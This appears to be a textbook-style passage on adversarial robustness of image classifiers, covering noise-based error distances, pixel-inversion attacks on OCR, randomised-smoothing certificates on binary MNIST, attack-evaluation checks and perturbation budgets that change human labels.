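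For individual images, the distance at which an attack finds an error can differ from the predicted distance by a factor of about two. In a CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the error rate for this example as 0.21%, for which the formula yields 0.114. A rate of 2.1% yields 0.081, so one of the printed numbers is probably a mistake.) In an ImageNet example, the formula predicted 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189.

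The ImageNet prediction covered only one wrong label, miniature poodle. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at a distance of 0.024, about eight times closer. A tester who uses the formula should therefore count every kind of error under noise, and even then treat the result as an estimate.

Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for every classifier. Start from noisy copies of an image instead of the clean one. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of them, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

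$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. The expression is the same as before, but it is now an upper limit that no architecture or training method can beat. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. To move that distance to 0.5, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million. The theorem does not apply to the clean image itself, which could in principle lie further from any error. For the five models they tested, the measured distances from noisy copies were already close to the theoretical limit.

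These results make noise tests useful in adversarial research. Some supposed defences stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless to an attacker, without moving the errors any further from the clean images. Ford and colleagues recommend also checking accuracy under noise, which should usually improve if a defence really moves the errors away. In their experiments, training on noisy images and training on attacked images each improved both kinds of robustness, though noise training helped more against noise and adversarial training helped more against attacks.

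The link is specific to added noise and $\ell_2$ distance, and it tells us nothing direct about skew or shadow.

### How few inversions are enough

An adversary cannot hide an attack on a black-and-white image by changing every pixel a little, because each pixel either flips or stays as it is. Balkanski and colleagues still found that, in many cases, flipping a single well-chosen pixel made the text-recognition program Tesseract read a printed word as a different English word. Commercial products for reading cheques were considerably harder to fool, but they were also vulnerable.

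The basic search measures how much inverting each pixel would lower the model's confidence in the right answer, inverts the most damaging one, and repeats until the answer changes. A lone black speck on white paper is easy to see, so a second version inverts pixels only along the edges of strokes. This changes more pixels but is much less noticeable, since a slightly ragged edge looks like ordinary printing. The damage resembles the edge noise in Kanungo's model of document defects, except that the search selects which pixels to invert.

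Balkanski and colleagues also prove that some classifiers resist many inversions, so no attack is guaranteed to fool every model with only a few. For images of 784 pixels and ten classes, their theorem implies that there is a linear classifier for which the most robust image in each class keeps its label after any 165 inversions. For an image drawn at random, a separate theorem about two classes guarantees an average of only 3.5 inversions, and random black-and-white images look like static. The theorems therefore don't show that a useful digit reader can resist many inversions.

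### From an inversion test to a guarantee

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Randomised smoothing can prove robustness using random inversion. The tester makes many copies of the image, inverts each pixel of each copy with a fixed probability, runs the model on every copy and returns the majority label. Lee and colleagues calculated how far an adversary can shift that vote by altering the original image.

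Suppose the inversion rate is 0.2 and the adversary inverts one pixel of the handwritten 3 before the copies are made. The attack doesn't change the distribution of the other 783 pixels in the copies. The attacked pixel appears in its original colour in 20% of copies instead of 80%.

Let $a$ be the share of correct answers among copies where this pixel has its original colour, and $b$ the share among copies where it has the opposite colour. The overall share of correct answers before the attack is

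$$s = 0.8a + 0.2b$$

and after the attack it is

$$s' = 0.2a + 0.8b$$

The tester knows $s$ from the inversion test but doesn't know $a$ and $b$. The worst case is a model that depends on this pixel as heavily as $s$ allows. Its correct answers fall first on the copies with the original colour, which become rare after the attack. If $s$ is at least 0.8, that means $a = 1$ and $b = (s-0.8)/0.2$, and therefore

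$$s' \ge 0.2 + 4\,(s-0.8)$$

The right-hand side exceeds one half when $s$ exceeds 0.875, so if the model labels more than 87.5% of the noisy copies correctly, inverting any one pixel cannot overturn the majority, however the model works. At 90%, for example, the adversary cannot lower the correct share below 60%.

The same reasoning extends to more pixels. The tester sorts the copies by how many of the attacked pixels show their original colour and again assumes that the correct answers fall where the attack hurts most. The required share rises quickly with the number of attacked pixels. Lee and colleagues applied the method to the 10,000 MNIST test digits, thresholded to black and white, using a small convolutional network they had trained on inverted digits. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each digit and allowed for sampling error in the vote. Certified accuracy is the share of digits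 for which the majority vote is correct and the adversary provably can't change it.

| Pixels the adversary may invert | Correct copies needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 77.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 35.7% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 20.2% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 9.7% |

Certified accuracy barely changes between three and four pixels because the required share barely changes either.

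The guarantees understate the network's robustness. Lee and colleagues also tried every possible one-pixel and two-pixel attack, which is feasible for such small budgets, and found true robust accuracies of 95.4% and 92.6%. The guaranteed accuracy is close for one pixel, at 92.1%, but 15 points too low for two. This is because the guarantee has to hold for any model with the same share of correct votes, including models far more sensitive to the attacked pixels than this network.

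The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the underlying network, given a single clean image, may still fail after one inversion. The guarantee also requires a network that classifies noisy digits accurately. The small convolutional network of Tsybina and colleagues, whose accuracy was at chance at inversion rates of 0.15 and above, would give no useful guarantee at 0.2.

An ordinary inversion test collects most of what this method needs but usually throws it away by averaging over images. An average accuracy of 95% at $p = 0.2$ could mean that the model gets every digit right in 95% of copies, in which case the vote resists a one-pixel attack on all of them. It could also mean that the model always reads 95% of the digits and never reads the rest. The average alone still gives a lower limit. If a share $g$ of the digits exceeds the 87.5% threshold, the average accuracy $A$ can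 be at most $g + 0.875(1-g)$, so

$$g \ge \frac{A-0.875}{0.125}$$

If the average share of correct answers is 95%, at least 60% of the digits are guaranteed against one inversion, ignoring sampling error. A tester who records the share for each digit can count these digits exactly.

### More noise, wider guarantees and less accuracy

Raising the inversion rate lowers the share required for a one-pixel guarantee, from 94.4% at a rate of 0.1 to 87.5% at 0.2, 78.6% at 0.3 and 66.7% at 0.4. But the model has to reach that share on noisier copies, which makes the right answer harder to get.

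Lee and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off, though their noise replaces colour values instead of inverting pixels. When noise replaced half of the values, the vote was correct on 66.6% of photographs without an adversary. It was guaranteed to be correct on 38.8% if an adversary changed two values, and on none if the adversary changed three. When noise replaced 80% of the values, accuracy without an adversary fell to 52.4%, but the vote was still guaranteed to be correct on 17.6% if an adversary changed seven values.

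At an inversion rate of 0.5, the trade-off reaches its limit. The two equations above become

$$s' = 0.5a + 0.5b = s$$

so the attack has no effect on the vote. The same is true for any number of attacked pixels, because a fully randomised copy has the same distribution whatever the original image was. The vote resists all 784 inversions, and the adversary could replace the 3 with a 7 without changing a single vote on average.

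This guarantee is worthless because the output no longer depends on the image. If the network labels 70% of static as 8, the majority vote is 8 for every digit. The vote is correct only on the 8s, so certified accuracy is 10% at every budget. A classifier that always answers 8 gets the same score with much less computation. Robust accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the accuracy of a model that ignores the image.

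### Chance for noise, zero for an attack

The worst possible random inversion leaves a classifier of the ten digits at 10% accuracy. An adversary with no limit on how much it can change an image can reduce accuracy to 0%, unless the model gives every image the same label. For example, an adversary that knows an image shows a 3 can replace it with any image that the model labels as something else.

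Random noise can't reduce accuracy below chance because it contains no information about the label. It sometimes pushes the model away from the right answer and sometimes towards it, and the two balance out at chance. An adversary uses the label to push the model only away from the right answer.

If damaged images held no information about their labels, a model choosing among ten equally frequent labels would score 10%, apart from sampling error. A score clearly below 10% means the images still carry information about their labels, but the model is using it wrongly. Adversarial attacks and colour inversion can both cause this.

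Carlini and colleagues use these end points to check whether an attack is working. They wrote their advice for researchers who propose defences, since many published defences had turned out to be weak once someone attacked them properly. Among their checks are:

- Raising the budget should never lower the success of an attack.
- With no limit on the budget, accuracy should reach 0%. If it levels off above that, the attack is faulty.
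- Random search should find fewer errors than a gradient-based attack. If it finds errors that the attack missed, the attack needs work.
- Some budgets are so large that no classifier can beat guessing, so a defence that appears to do so has a mistake in its evaluation.

An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.5 is the clearest case of an impossible budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the adversary can turn any image into the same plain grey picture. The model gives that picture one label, which is right for one image in ten if there are ten equally frequent classes, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. This budget is about 16 times the one on RobustBench's main leaderboard.

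An adversary can blank a black-and-white image by erasing its ink, though it can't turn the pixels mid-grey. Erasing the 3 from the running example takes 100 inversions, one for each ink pixel, and the same budget erases any digit with 100 or fewer ink pixels. Random inversion at a rate of 0.13 also changes 100 pixels on average, but leaves the digit easy to read. Random inversion has to change about 392 pixels to destroy all the information.

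The perturbation budget at which robustness becomes impossible can be smaller still when two images with different labels are close together. Carlini and colleagues point out that the median $\ell_2$ distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, so no defence can claim median robustness beyond that distance. For any such pair, the limit is half the distance between the images, because a classifier that labels both correctly has to change its answer somewhere between them. If they are less than 9 apart, at least one of them has an error within 4.5.

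Random search is useful for checking an attack, but it is a poor substitute for one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random tries. A million tries have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, so the tester will almost certainly conclude that the system is safe. An adversary who uses the gradient to search may find the failure quickly.

### Budgets that change the right answer

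A perturbation budget can be too large to be meaningful long before it is large enough to turn any image plain grey. The usual score treats the original label as correct for every altered image within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people to label altered MNIST digits.

The researchers built the images without reference to any model. Each attack started from 100 test digits. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar training image with a different label, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then moved the digit towards that image as far as the budget permitted. The researchers also made some images by hand. They counted a label as changed if at least about 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

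| Attack | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0% |
| Changing a limited number of pixels ($\ell_0$) | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then used the images for the 0.4 budget to test a model proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. People gave the original label to similar shares of the images (63% and 12%), so the model was apparently wrong on nearly all the others. The proof was correct, but when an image had become a different digit, the label it guaranteed was wrong.

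Thresholding may help explain how a model can have such a strong guarantee. A background pixel at 0 can rise no higher than 0.4, and a stroke pixel at 1 can fall no lower than 0.6, so thresholding at 0.5 returns both to their original values. A person looking at the same image sees a grey 5 appear as the old 3 fades, and answers 5.

Tramèr and colleagues found that models that were more robust by the usual measure disagreed with people more often on these images. Even models robust to budgets below 0.1 did worse on them than models with no defence. Raising robust accuracy at a budget large enough to change some labels therefore makes a model worse at the actual task, at least on those images.

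Photographs have the same problem in principle. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an $\ell_2$ change of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch clearly recognisable. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, such noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 per colour value. Budgets for photographs are normally too small for this to matter. For example, RobustBench's $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, though CIFAR-10 images are much smaller.

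Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a distance measure that would solve this problem is as hard as the recognition task itself. Suppose a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. A program could then classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example, which would make the model under test unnecessary.

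Random inversion largely avoids this difficulty because it almost never produces a convincing new digit. At an inversion rate of 0.1, the 20 pixels that turn a 3 into a 5 in Tramèr and colleagues' example have a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of all flipping.
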